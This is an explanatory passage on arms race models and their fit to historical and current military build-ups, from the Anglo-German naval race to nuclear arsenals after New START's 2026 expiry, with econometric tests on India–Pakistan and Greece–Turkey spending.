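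In the earlier example, each missile destroys half a missile on average, and a state can tolerate retaliation by 20 missiles but not by 100. If each side has 30 missiles, only 15 would survive a first strike, so both sides have a reason to attack first. At 100 each, 50 would survive, which is too many to invite an attack but too few to deter one reliably. At 200 or more each, at least 100 would survive, so each side deters the other. Cutting from 400 each to 200 would be safe, but cutting to 30 would be dangerous.

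By this model's logic, two states that would be safe at 400 each may not survive an uneven buildup to that level. If one side reaches 400 while the other still has 100, the larger force can destroy the smaller one completely.

Mutual deterrence sets a minimum for each arsenal but no maximum. Intriligator and Brito treat weapons beyond that minimum as an advantage. They conclude that the growth of American and Soviet arsenals in the 1960s and 1970s reduced the chance of war and insured against improvements in weapons. If extra missiles are an advantage, the model cannot explain why a state would stop at 200. One possible reason, from Waddell, is that pursuing supremacy is futile because the weaker side can undo it more cheaply. In the example, a state that wants to keep its ability to strike first must build two missiles for each one its rival adds.

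Mayer (1986), in *Arms Races and War Initiation*, challenges the conditions for attack and the account of nuclear war in Intriligator and Brito's model. Most of Mayer's alternative models suggest that arms races are unlikely to produce a stable peace, and in at least one, mutual deterrence may be impossible at any level of arms. Near-complete disarmament is still dangerous if security means the ability to punish an attacker, but Mayer finds that cuts to moderate levels would not raise the chance of war and might lower it.

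In the three-warhead example, changing one assumption about damage is enough to change the conclusion. If damage is proportional to the attacking force, equal arsenals of any size give each side an incentive to strike first. But if each additional warhead aimed at the same silo adds less damage, 800 missiles on each side are enough for mutual deterrence.

In their reply, *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model*, Intriligator and Brito (1986) accept that a theoretical model's results depend on its assumptions but maintain that all of Mayer's variations support their main point. That is fair if the point is only that arms races can lead to either peace or war. The stronger claim that the American–Soviet build-up made war less likely still depends on their original assumptions or similar ones.

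The historical record does not fit the model easily either. Kugler and Zagare's *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence* (1990) reports that Intriligator and Brito date the superpowers' arrival at mutual deterrence to around 1974. Before then, they passed through stages in which, according to the model, at least one could have attacked, yet neither did. One explanation is that the United States was satisfied with the status quo. Kugler and Zagare doubt that satisfaction with the status quo also explains why the Soviet Union did not attack China's much smaller nuclear force during the Sino-Soviet rift.

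Intriligator and Brito's model assumes that states want to attack and are deterred only by the expected losses. In *Arms Races and the Opportunity for Peace*, Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman (1988) also vary foreign policy aims and information, and find that arms races are neither necessary nor sufficient for either war or peace. If many governments have no wish to attack, small arsenals are safer than the model implies, and a state may stop building well before it has an assured ability to retaliate.

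### Income, accuracy and missile defence

A buildup can level off because a state has enough weapons or because it has reached its budget limit, but these two explanations predict different reactions to change. Suppose each of two equal rivals can afford to buy and maintain 300 missiles. If each wants 100 missiles to survive an attack by the other, and each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying one of the target's missiles, each needs only 200.

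| What changes for both sides | Missiles each, if only the budget limits them | Missiles each, if they build just enough to retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 200 |
| Income doubles, and the arms budget with it | 600 | 200 |
| Accuracy raises the chance of destroying a missile to 80% | 300 | 500 |
| City defences stop half of the retaliating missiles | 300, or fewer if defences use the same budget | 400 |
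| Silo defences cut the chance of destroying a missile to 25% | 300, or fewer if defences use the same budget | 133 |

Missile defence can raise or lower the number of missiles a state needs for retaliation. City defences reduce the damage from retaliation, so the rival needs more missiles to get through, while silo defences let more of a state's own missiles survive an attack, so it needs fewer. Kent (2008), in *Thinking About America's Defense*, recalls a 1960s American study which found that an opponent could overwhelm damage-limiting defences for less than the defences cost to build. The finding helped to move American policy towards a secure ability to retaliate.

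The two columns differ most clearly when income doubles, but real governments may fall somewhere between them. In Brito and Intriligator's model, paying for a missile is less of a sacrifice for a richer public, so the government may buy more. In Fearon's example with uncertain victory, the stopping level also rises, from three units to four, if both sides' incomes double while the price of a unit stays the same. If the extra income also lets each side build twice as much before the other can respond, each unit is twice as large, so the number of missiles rises further. A stock that stays flat while income grows is therefore good evidence against a binding budget ceiling, but a stock that grows with income does not rule out sufficiency.

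Both limits can apply to the same state, and the lower one stops the build-up. In the example, each side reaches sufficiency first, at 200 missiles. After the improvement in accuracy, each side wants 500 but can afford only 300, of which 60 would survive a first strike. The race still levels off, but neither side can retaliate as strongly as it thinks it needs to.

A government in this position might do better to protect its missiles than to ask for a larger budget. If it and its rival both hid their missiles on submarines or mobile launchers, the chance of losing each one might fall to 10%. Each side would then need about 111 missiles, fewer than before accuracy improved.

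## Have real military build-ups levelled off?

Many real build-ups have levelled off, but usually by only one measure. The number of ships or warheads stopped rising while each one became more powerful, or governments moved the money to a different weapon. Most of the largest build-ups ended in a war, a treaty or a political collapse, and few settled into an equilibrium like the one in the models.

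| Build-up | What levelled off | Sense of levelling off | What kept changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| German battle fleet, 1912–14 | New ships, at two or three a year | Constant yearly addition | Size of the fleet and its guns |
| Battleships of five navies, 1922–36 | Total tonnage | Constant stock, by treaty | Cruisers and aircraft carriers |
| American warheads, 1970–89 | Number of warheads | Constant stock, roughly | Accuracy, warheads per missile |
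| Soviet warheads, 1970–86 | New warheads, at about 1,800 a year | Constant yearly addition | Number of warheads |
| Chinese warheads, 2020–26 | Nothing for certain | Possibly a rising ceiling | Numbers of warheads and missiles |
| Chinese military spending, 2016–25 | Share of national income, at 1.7% | Constant share | Spending, up 62% |

### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a battle fleet that could threaten Britain's in the North Sea. In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made earlier ones obsolete. Britain's large lead in older ships lost most of its value, and both countries had to build new fleets almost from scratch. The table shows the combined number of new-type battleships and battlecruisers each government ordered in each budget year.

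| | 1905 | 1906 | 1907 | 1908 | 1909 | 1910 | 1911 | 1912 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Germany | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Britain ordered only two ships in 1908, then eight in 1909 after reports that Germany was secretly building faster than its published programme. The reports turned out to be exaggerated. British dominions and colonies paid for three more ships, which brings the totals to 42 for Britain and 26 for Germany, a ratio of 1.6. The Admiralty was aiming for 60% more of these ships than Germany had.

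Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German programme, originally wanted two ships for every three British ones. Multiplying Britain's desired ratio of 1.6 by Germany's two-thirds gives 1.07. Under the stability condition that follows from Caspary's objection to Richardson, a product above one means no pair of large fleets can satisfy both sides. In February 1913 Tirpitz told a committee of the German parliament that ten ships to Britain's sixteen would be acceptable. That lowered the product to exactly one, so the two aims no longer conflicted. The new ratio did not limit the size of the fleets, since 100 German ships against 160 British ones would have suited both governments as well as 10 against 16.

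From 1912, German law limited the fleet to 41 battleships and 20 large cruisers, each to serve for 20 years, which implies about three new ships a year for ever. To stay 60% ahead, Britain would have needed about 98 ships, or five new ones a year if its ships lasted as long. By 1913 both countries were ordering ships at close to these rates. Their yearly additions had levelled off, and their stocks would have levelled off too after another fifteen years or so if nothing had changed. But war broke out in August 1914, when Germany had about 17 of the new ships in service and Britain about 29.

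Germany's slowdown in 1912 was partly planned, because a law of 1908 had scheduled four ships a year only until 1911. Tirpitz wanted to continue at three a year but got fewer, partly because of money. Germany's first dreadnoughts cost about 37 million marks each, and those it ordered in 1913 cost about 50 million. The central government had few direct taxes of its own, whereas Britain had raised taxes on high incomes in 1909 to pay for battleships and old-age pensions. The British lead was another reason, since Britain had shown it would outbuild any German increase.

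The army was probably the navy's decisive competitor for money. In 1913 Germany enlarged the army by more than 100,000 men and raised about a billion marks for this, enough for twenty battleships, through a one-off levy on wealth and high incomes. Germany had therefore not reached its resource ceiling. It thought strengthening the army against France and Russia was more urgent than building ships, and its total military spending rose steeply while naval construction slowed.

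A binding budget limit is easier to see in a smaller race. Starting in 1907, Brazil ordered three dreadnoughts, and Argentina and Chile responded by ordering two each. Brazil's income from rubber then collapsed, and in 1913 Brazil sold its unfinished third ship to the Ottoman Empire. None of the three countries bought another dreadnought.

### Battleships under treaty, 1922–36

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began a new round of battleship building. Japan's navy alone took about a third of its government's budget in 1921. At a conference in Washington, the three countries, together with France and Italy, agreed to stop. The treaty of February 1922 limited the total tonnage of each country's battleships and battlecruisers to these levels:

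| Country | Limit in tons |
|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 |
| France | 175,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 |

No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions, no country could start building one for ten years. After that, each country could replace a ship once it was 20 years old. The American limit allowed 15 ships of the maximum size, which meant three replacements every four years. This was a constant stock in the strict sense, and it lasted 14 years.

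The build-up continued in ships that the treaty restricted less. The United States had planned 16 battleships and battlecruisers in 1916. It completed three as battleships, turned two into aircraft carriers and gave up the rest. The treaty limited the total tonnage of carriers, but for cruisers it set only a maximum of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns per ship. Britain, Japan and the United States all built cruisers up to that size and did not agree on a limit to the total until 1930.

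A treaty of this kind limits the stock of weapons but does not necessarily change why states want to arm. Japan resented its lower ratio, gave notice in December 1934, and was free of the limits by the end of 1936. In 1937 it began building the battleship *Yamato*, which at about 64,000 tons was nearly twice the old maximum. The United States voted in 1940 to enlarge its navy by about 70%. If the treaty had reduced fear or grievance enough, the navies would have stayed near the limits after it lapsed.

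### American and Soviet warheads

The American figures below are official counts, but the Soviet ones are outside estimates and much less certain. Estimates of the Soviet peak in 1986 range from about 40,000 to 45,000 nuclear warheads.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,600 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 8,300 |
| 1970 | 26,008 | 11,700 |
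| 1980 | 24,104 | 30,000 |
| 1986 | 23,317 | 40,000 |

The American stock grew by more than 3,000 warheads a year in the late 1950s and peaked in 1967. It then declined gradually and stayed between about 22,000 and 29,000 from 1970 until the end of the 1980s. The Soviet stock overtook it in the late 1970s and kept rising for almost another decade.

This pattern is hard to reconcile with the simplest models, in which once both stocks are rising, neither can start to fall. The American stock started to fall while the Soviet stock was still rising, so something other than the Soviet total must have changed American behaviour.

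Cost is a weak explanation for why the stock stopped growing. The American economy roughly doubled in real terms between 1967 and 1989, so a fixed share of income would have paid for a much larger arsenal. The Vietnam War did compete for money in 1967, but the stock didn't start growing again after the war ended. The government had also begun to produce less weapons material in 1964, before the war became expensive.

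Sufficiency explains more, since it can explain why the United States stopped adding missiles. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, limited Minuteman, the main land-based missile, to 1,000, although the Air Force had wanted many more. Sufficiency does not explain the size of the stockpile, however. McNamara's department estimated that about 400 one-megaton warheads would be enough to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society, and a government that wanted only this capability would have stopped long before 31,000 warheads.

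Much of that size came from weapons for other purposes, such as nuclear shells, anti-aircraft missiles and bombs for a large bomber fleet. As long-range missiles took over from bombers, the United States retired many bombs, along with anti-aircraft warheads, which were of little use against missiles. New delivery systems account for a good part of the decline after 1967, because they made older warheads redundant faster than factories produced new ones.

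Treaties came too late to cause the American peak. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on long-range nuclear forces in 1972 (Knox, 2026, *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*). Those limits applied to missile launchers, not warheads.

The Soviet Union started far behind the United States, so a desire for parity could explain the growth of its arsenal until the late 1970s, but not the 10,000 or more warheads it added afterwards. Soviet planners also had to consider Britain, France and China, and they may have retired old weapons more slowly than the United States did. They may also have been reacting to the number of American warheads that could reach Soviet territory, which was still rising in the 1970s even though the American total was not.

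The nuclear build-up ended for political reasons. World stocks peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, and Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) note in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that most of the reduction since then took place in the 1990s. In the autumn of 1991, without negotiating a treaty, the American and Soviet presidents each announced that they would withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons. The American stockpile fell from 19,008 to 13,708 within a year. The two presidents had signed START I, a treaty on long-range weapons, in the summer of 1991, but it did not take effect until the end of 1994. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved, and by 1996 three of its successor states had given up all the nuclear weapons on their territory.

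### When the count falls and the capability rises

The number of American warheads peaked in 1967, but their combined explosive power peaked in 1960 at about 20,500 megatons and had fallen to about 2,400 by 1994. The average warhead had shrunk from 1.1 megatons to roughly 0.2, mainly because more accurate missiles did not need such large explosions.

For an attack on a protected target such as a missile silo, a common approximation makes a warhead's effectiveness proportional to

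Y^(2/3)/d²

where Y is the yield and d is the typical distance by which it misses. Halving the miss distance is worth as much as multiplying the yield by eight. A 0.3-megaton warhead that typically lands within 100 metres of a silo is about ten times as effective against it as a 9-megaton warhead that lands within 1,000 metres. An arsenal could thus lose nine-tenths of its megatonnage and become more dangerous to the other side's missiles.

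The number of warheads per missile mattered as much as the number of missiles. From 1967 until about 1980, the United States kept roughly 1,700 long-range missiles on land and at sea. In 1967 each missile could attack one target. In the 1970s the United States fitted most of them with several warheads that could fly to different targets, and by the end of the decade the same number of missiles could attack about 7,000 targets. Over the same period, the total US nuclear stockpile fell by about a fifth.

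Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, call such multiple warheads a "force multiplier" and report that they are widely considered among the most destabilizing developments in nuclear strategy. A single missile carrying them might destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, which pressures both sides to fire early in a crisis.

Battleships had changed in the same way. HMS *Dreadnought* could fire eight guns to one side, with a combined shell weight of about 3 tonnes. Each of the four ships that Britain ordered in 1912 also had eight guns, but their shells weighed about 7 tonnes in total, so the four ships could fire about as much as nine *Dreadnoughts*. A model whose x counts ships or warheads would have to adjust for these changes, or a mere change of design could look like saturation.

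### Nuclear arsenals in 2026

Nine countries had about 12,187 nuclear warheads at the beginning of 2026. Kristensen and Korda, whose chapter appears in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, also help compile the Federation of American Scientists' figures in the table. "Usable" warheads are those in military stockpiles, while the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

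| Country | Usable | Total | Trend in usable warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 | Possibly rising |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 | Stable or falling slowly |
| China | 620 | 620 | Rising |
| France | 290 | 370 | Stable, increase planned |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | Increase expected |
| India | 190 | 190 | Rising |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | Stable in 2025, increase expected |
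| Israel | 90 | 90 | Stable |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | Rising |

The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number of usable warheads rose by about 130 in 2025, to 9,745. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) counts this as the ninth yearly increase in a row. Part of the latest rise reflects new information about Russian forces rather than new weapons. Kristensen and Korda expect that new warheads may soon outnumber the retired ones dismantled each year.

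The American stockpile comes closest to a plateau today, with 3,750 warheads in 2020 and about 3,700 now. Keeping it there is expensive because the United States is replacing its land-based missiles, missile submarines and bombers. The new land-based missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost estimate. Russia's equivalent, Sarmat, is more than eight years late. Spending can therefore rise while a stockpile stays constant, and such delays can keep a stockpile from growing for years although neither government has decided that it has enough.

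China is the clearest case of growth. Its nuclear arsenal stayed small for decades, and in 2020 the Pentagon put it in the low 200s of warheads. By 2024 the Pentagon's figure was above 600. Growth then seems to have slowed, and SIPRI estimates that China added about 20 warheads in 2025. The Pentagon noted the slower production but still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would require adding at least 75 a year.

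In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) are cautious about such projections. The Pentagon seems to have assumed that China would keep adding warheads at the average rate of 2019–23. At that rate China would have 1,500 by 2035, a figure that appeared in the Pentagon's 2022 report but not in the last three. American intelligence has overestimated China's arsenal before. In 1984 it projected more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 more than 460 by 2020, which was over twice the number the Pentagon reported in 2020. Even the current estimate of 620 is hard to confirm, because it makes sense only if China has produced warheads for many of its new missile silos.

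China's supply of weapons material could limit its build-up. In 2023 it had about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons, probably enough for about 1,000 warheads, so it would have to make more plutonium to build many more than that. But it is building two reactors that could, by some estimates, yield 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for more than 100 warheads at the same amount per warhead. China says the reactors are for civilian use only, and at the start of 2026 it was unclear whether the first was generating electricity.

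Where China will stop also depends on its aims. If it wants to be sure of retaliating after a first strike, better American missile defences or more accurate American missiles would raise the number of warheads it needs. Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted* reports that the nuclear expert Tong Zhao instead attributes the build-up largely to a belief that apparent Chinese weakness invited American assertiveness. If the aim is to avoid looking weak, no particular number of warheads would satisfy it.

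China is far from parity with the United States in warheads, with about a sixth as many usable ones. Even if China had 1,500, it would have less than half as many as the American stockpile. But it already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia.

### After New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, New START, expired in February 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never properly resumed.

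The treaty capped deployed weapons but not warheads in storage. The United States has about 1,900 stored warheads and Russia about 2,600, although most of Russia's are for short-range weapons. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, warns that both countries could quickly put stored warheads on missiles they already have. The number of deployed warheads could therefore jump without any new production, and factory limits like those in the models would not slow the increase.

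Both countries had planned their new missiles and submarines assuming that neither would exceed the treaty's limits, which is a reason to expect some restraint. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* reports that Russian officials said Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. President Trump declined to extend the treaty and asked for a new one. *No Extension of the New START Treaty* (Schneider, 2026) quotes a statement in which he called the treaty "badly negotiated". SIPRI's latest figures are for January 2026, so they cannot show whether either side has added warheads since the treaty lapsed. Later figures will be less reliable, because the treaty's official data are no longer available.

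Trump also wants to include China, which insists that the two larger powers make substantial cuts first. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the leaders of the three countries declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks. Apart from short gaps between agreements, this is the first time since 1972 that the two largest arsenals have had no treaty ceiling and no successor treaty under negotiation.

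### Military spending

World military spending has not levelled off in real terms. It fell after the Soviet collapse, but 2025 was the eleventh year of growth in a row. SIPRI (2026) puts the 2025 total at $2,887 billion, the highest it has recorded. After inflation, that is 41% more than in 2016, an average rise of almost 4% a year. Spending grew by only 2.9% in 2025, mainly because the United States approved no new military aid for Ukraine, but it grew by 9.2% outside the United States.

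Military spending rose from 2.2% of world income in 2016 to 2.5% in 2025. This share is much steadier than the amount spent, and in some countries the two moved in opposite directions.

| Country | Change in real spending, 2016–25 | Share of national income, 2016 | Share of national income, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +11% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| China | +62% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| India | +39% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
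| Germany | +118% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Russia | +96% | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| Ukraine | +1,501% | 3.7% | 40% |

For a decade, China has spent a nearly constant share of its national income on its armed forces, about 1.7%, while the amount it spent grew by about 5.5% a year.

An analyst who had estimated Germany's or Ukraine's resource ceiling from its peacetime budgets would have set it much too low. Germany has strict rules on government borrowing, but in 2025 it exempted military spending above 1% of national income from them, and it has pledged to spend 3.5% on its military by 2029. Ukraine spent an ordinary share of its national income on its military before the full-scale Russian invasion and now spends more than ten times that share, with the help of foreign aid.

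In wartime, spending can rise while stocks fall, because much of the money replaces losses. Russia has lost many aircraft and armoured vehicles in Ukraine and has partly made up for these losses with drones. It has also shifted towards buying cheaper weapons in large numbers, the reverse of the Cold War move to fewer but better warheads.

### How build-ups end

Richardson answered the objection that a runaway arms race might end in bankruptcy by saying that no state was known to have gone bankrupt in this way. That still appears to be true, though the Soviet Union comes closest. Its military burden was heavy and its economy was failing, but historians disagree about how much the military burden caused the economic failure. Its leaders had also begun to negotiate large arms reductions before the state collapsed.

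Arms races do not usually end in war either. Richardson found that historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, though he suspected they had missed some. Later researchers broadly agree that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, such as between long-standing rivals, but disagree about whether arms races help to cause wars or are only a symptom of the hostility that causes them. Some results suggest that nuclear weapons reduce the danger.

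Richardson thought that the warning sign was acceleration, a yearly increase that keeps growing. Before 1914, the combined military spending of the European powers was accelerating as money went to their armies. But German naval construction had slowed and relations with Britain had improved, so an observer who followed only the battleships would have concluded that the danger was passing.

The Cold War build-up fits less well. The Soviet nuclear stockpile kept growing by a large number each year until 1986, and the race ended in reductions. Richardson's idea that x stands for threats minus cooperation allows for such an ending, because better relations can offset existing arms. But cooperation does not guarantee this outcome, since trade between the two European alliances was growing before the First World War.

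Plateaus have ended too, sometimes after decades. China kept a small nuclear force for about half a century before it began to expand rapidly. Britain planned to cut its stockpile to 180 warheads by the mid-2020s, but in 2021 it raised the upper limit to 260. Germany spent no more than 2% of its income on defence in any year from 1991 to 2024, but exceeded that level in 2025.

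## Do the data support fear coefficients or saturation terms?

The data give patchy support for fear coefficients and very little for saturation terms. Researchers have found that states reacted to a rival's arms in some periods, but the estimates often change with the years studied or the statistical test used. Saturation is harder to detect because, for decades, a race that will level off can look almost the same as one that won't.

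### Richardson's test

In *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, Richardson (1938) compared the equations with the defence budgets of the two European alliances before the First World War. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduces the figures, in millions of pounds.

| | 1909 | 1910 | 1911 | 1912 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Russia | 115.3 | 119.4 | 127.8 | 145.0 | 166.7 |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 83.9 | 85.4 | 87.1 | 93.7 | 122.3 |
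| Total | 199.2 | 204.8 | 214.9 | 238.7 | 289.0 |
| Increase in the total | – | 5.6 | 10.1 | 23.8 | 50.3 |

Richardson assumed that both alliances had the same fear coefficient, k, and the same fatigue coefficient, a. Adding the two equations then gives

dS/dt = (k − a)(S − S₀)

where S is the combined spending and S₀ is the threshold at which it neither rises nor falls. If the model is right, a graph of the yearly increase against the total should be a straight line. Five budgets give four points, and they lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of 0.73 a year that meets the axis at about £195 million. The line accounts for 99.9% of the variation. A line through the first three points would have predicted the fourth to within £1 million. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes Richardson's surprise at the "marvelously good fit" and his conclusion that foreign politics then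 had "a rather machine-like quality".

But the slope gives only the fear coefficient k minus the fatigue coefficient a. Fear of 1.03 and fatigue of 0.3 give 0.73, and so does fear of 0.73 with no fatigue. Even k = 0 fits equally well, with a = −0.73, if each alliance's spending drove its own further growth for domestic reasons. The threshold is just as ambiguous. Richardson took it as a measure of goodwill, because he subtracted cooperation, such as trade, from defence spending. It could mean cooperation worth £195 million and no grievances, or cooperation worth £245 million and combined grievances that pushed spending up by about £37 million a year.

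The fit also depends on adding the alliances together. If each has its own equation, the same budgets give these best estimates:

| | Effect of own spending | Effect of the rival's spending |
|---|---|---|
| France and Russia | +0.92 | −0.76 |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | +1.44 | −0.16 |

Both signs are the opposite of what Richardson's model requires. Each alliance's own spending seems to speed up its buildup, and its rival's spending seems to slow it. These estimates are unreliable because each row fits three coefficients to four points. But they do show that a near-perfect fit for the total is not evidence that the alliances were reacting to each other. Rattinger goes further and says that the pre-war data disconfirm the two-nation model.

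### Why growth alone cannot reveal a reaction

Smith describes this as an identification problem, meaning that quite different models can predict the same data. Imagine two states with 100 missiles each, both growing by 5% a year. Perhaps each expands for domestic reasons and ignores the other:

dx/dt = 0.05x

Or perhaps each reacts to the other and would disarm if left alone:

dx/dt = 0.10y − 0.05x

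As long as the two stocks are equal, both equations give growth of 5% a year, so a longer or more accurate record would not help distinguish them.

A shock to one state's arsenal would help show whether its rival is reacting to that arsenal or building for domestic reasons. Suppose an accident destroys half of the state's missiles. If the rival is building for domestic reasons, it keeps adding 5 missiles a year. If it is reacting, its fear term drops from 10 to 5, fatigue cancels the remaining 5, and its build-up stops for the time being.

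Real events rarely affect only one side. Two states may both be responding to a third, as Smith points out, or to an ally. *The Green Peace Dividend* (2024) examines what 13 NATO countries did after unexpected increases in American military spending. Greece and Turkey are among the 13, and if both respond to such increases, their budgets may move together because of American decisions. The paper gives no estimate of how adversaries responded, partly because its data lack separate figures for Russia before the Soviet collapse.

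Timing can also mislead, because a state that learns of its rival's plans may build first, so that its reaction appears in the data before the rival's buildup.

It is also hard to tell whether a state reacts slowly because it is slow to revise its estimate of the rival's strength or because it is slow to build the weapons it wants. Rattinger derives an equation that allows for both, but swapping the two speeds leaves its coefficients unchanged. Apart from the pattern of random errors, a state that corrects 20% of its misjudgement and closes 50% of the gap in its arsenal each year therefore looks the same as one that corrects 50% and closes 20%. Better intelligence would speed up the first state's reaction much more than the second's.

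### Do weapons programmes need a rival?

The political scientist Dieter Senghaas rejected altogether the idea that states arm in reaction to each other. Smith quotes his view that research on the histories of individual weapons systems shows it to be "at least highly dubious, if not completely false". On this account, internal demands drive a state's armaments policy. A missile designer needs a new contract when the current one ends, and an air force wants a successor to its bomber. The state cites its rival's weapons to justify programmes that would have gone ahead anyway.

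Smith also reports Nils Petter Gleditsch's long list of possible causes, which fall into four levels. Some lie inside the state, such as interest groups. Others concern the kind of state it is, such as whether it leads an alliance or has an authoritarian government. The third level is its relations with rivals and allies, and the fourth is the wider world, including long economic upswings and pressure from new technology. Richardson's fear coefficients cover only part of the third level.

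A race may need both domestic pressure and fear, though. Suppose two identical rivals have a fatigue coefficient of 0.3 and a fear coefficient of 0.25. Their stocks settle because fatigue is stronger. Now suppose domestic interests in each country also secure new weapons equal to 10% of its existing stock each year. This reduces net fatigue to 0.2, which would still stop a build-up in a state with no rival. But it is less than the fear coefficient, so the two rivals' stocks grow without limit, at a rate that tends to 5% a year. Removing either the domestic pressure or the fear would end the race.

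The histories Senghaas relied on also explain a state's choice of weapons better than they explain how much it spent. Officials may choose between a bomber and a missile for purely domestic reasons while the total budget still follows the rival's.

### India and Pakistan

To estimate a fear coefficient from yearly data, researchers usually turn Richardson's equation into one with yearly steps:

xₜ − xₜ₋₁ = kyₜ₋₁ − axₜ₋₁ + g + error

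Researchers then check whether k differs from zero by more than chance would explain. To do this, they have to choose a measure of arms, an exchange rate, the length of the delay, and which other influences to include, such as national income. Smith warns that a failed test may mean only that one of these choices was wrong, and that researchers can keep trying combinations until one confirms what they already believed.

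India and Pakistan provide some of the best evidence for a fear coefficient. Dunne and Smith (2007) used them as their example of Richardson's model in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*. Smith later wrote that the two countries' military spending, in constant dollars, showed a fairly stable pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997. The pattern seems to have broken down after that, at about the time both countries tested nuclear weapons.

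The gap has since widened. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Danger of Optimism* cites SIPRI figures showing that India spent 5.7 times as much as Pakistan on its military in 2018 and more than eight times as much in 2024. If Pakistan were still trying to maintain a fixed ratio, the gap should not have grown so much. Pakistan may have reached the limit of what it can afford, which would support a saturation term. But it may also rely on nuclear weapons to deter a larger army, or believe that India's extra spending is aimed at China. We cannot tell from the spending ratio alone which explanation is right.

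Dunne and Smith conclude that reaction coefficients are unlikely to stay constant, and that analysts cannot study two countries without considering the wider strategic setting. They suggest that data from many countries may still give a useful average. That average could help estimate how much one country's build-up costs its neighbours, but a forecast for a particular pair needs that pair's own coefficients.

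### Greece and Turkey

Greece and Turkey are both NATO members but have long been rivals, with disputes over Cyprus, the Aegean Sea and, more recently, offshore gas. *The Greek-Turkish rivalry* (Karamanis and Kechrinioti, 2023) reviews decades of attempts to find an arms race between them. The table shows some of their results and two from 2025. A causality test here checks whether one country's past spending improves predictions of the other's spending beyond what the other's own past spending provides.

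| Years | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1949–75 | Causality tests | Each reacts to the other |
| 1957–2013 | Causality tests | Neither reacts |
| 1958–2004 | Model in which spending switches between regimes | Neither reacts |
| 1960–2016 | Causality tests that treat rises and cuts separately | Each reacts to the other |
| 1960–2016 | Causality tests with resampled data | Only one reacts |
| 1960–2020 | Bayesian model of four measures of arms | Neither reacts |
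| 1953–2024 | Causality tests | Greece reacts to Turkey |

The two results for 1960–2016 come from a single study, so the choice of test alone can change the answer. Studies also differ on which country reacts to the other. One found that when Greek and Turkish spending drift from their long-run relationship, Turkish spending adjusts but Greek spending does not.

*The Evolving Balance of Power between Greece and Türkiye* (Papanikos, 2025) reports that, for 1953–2024, Turkish military spending in the previous four years helps predict Greek spending, with a p-value of 0.023. If there were no relationship, one this strong would appear by chance in about one in 43 tests. The p-value for the effect of Greek spending on Turkish spending is 0.461, so there is no evidence that Turkey reacts to Greece. Researchers have run many tests on this rivalry, so a single p-value of 0.023 is only modest evidence.

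Kechrinioti and Karamanis (2025), in *The Greek-Turkish Rivalry*, find no significant effect in either direction for 1960–2020. Their method starts by assuming that most coefficients are close to zero. This reduces the risk of mistaking noise for a pattern but also makes a weak reaction harder to detect, so the result does not prove that the two countries ignore each other.

In *Is there an arms race between Greece and Turkey?*, Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005) find that the two countries' spending is cointegrated, which means that each series wanders but the two keep some long-run relationship, though not the kind Richardson's model predicts. According to Karamanis and Kechrinioti's summary, the adjustment occurs in the share of income that each country spends on arms, and income itself plays an important part.

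Greek military spending fell sharply after 2008 because of the country's financial crisis, which had little to do with Turkey. If Turkey had been reacting mainly to Greece, its build-up should have slowed. Instead, Turkish military spending rose from about $10 billion in 2010 to $22 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation. Papanikos attributes the rise to Turkey's ambition to become the leading power in the region.

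Rattinger suggested that states may respond to a rival's increases but ignore its reductions. That could explain why Turkey did not cut its spending, but not why Turkey more than doubled it. Where states do respond this way, the case for one-sided restraint is weaker, because a state that disarms first will not lead its rival to do the same.

### Ethiopia, Eritrea and simulated races

Beckmann and colleagues looked for signs of fear and fatigue in the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea from 1998 to 2000. They took daily reports of each side's actions from a database of news events and scored each action for hostility or cooperation. The daily score measured escalation, and the running total served as the stock of hostility.

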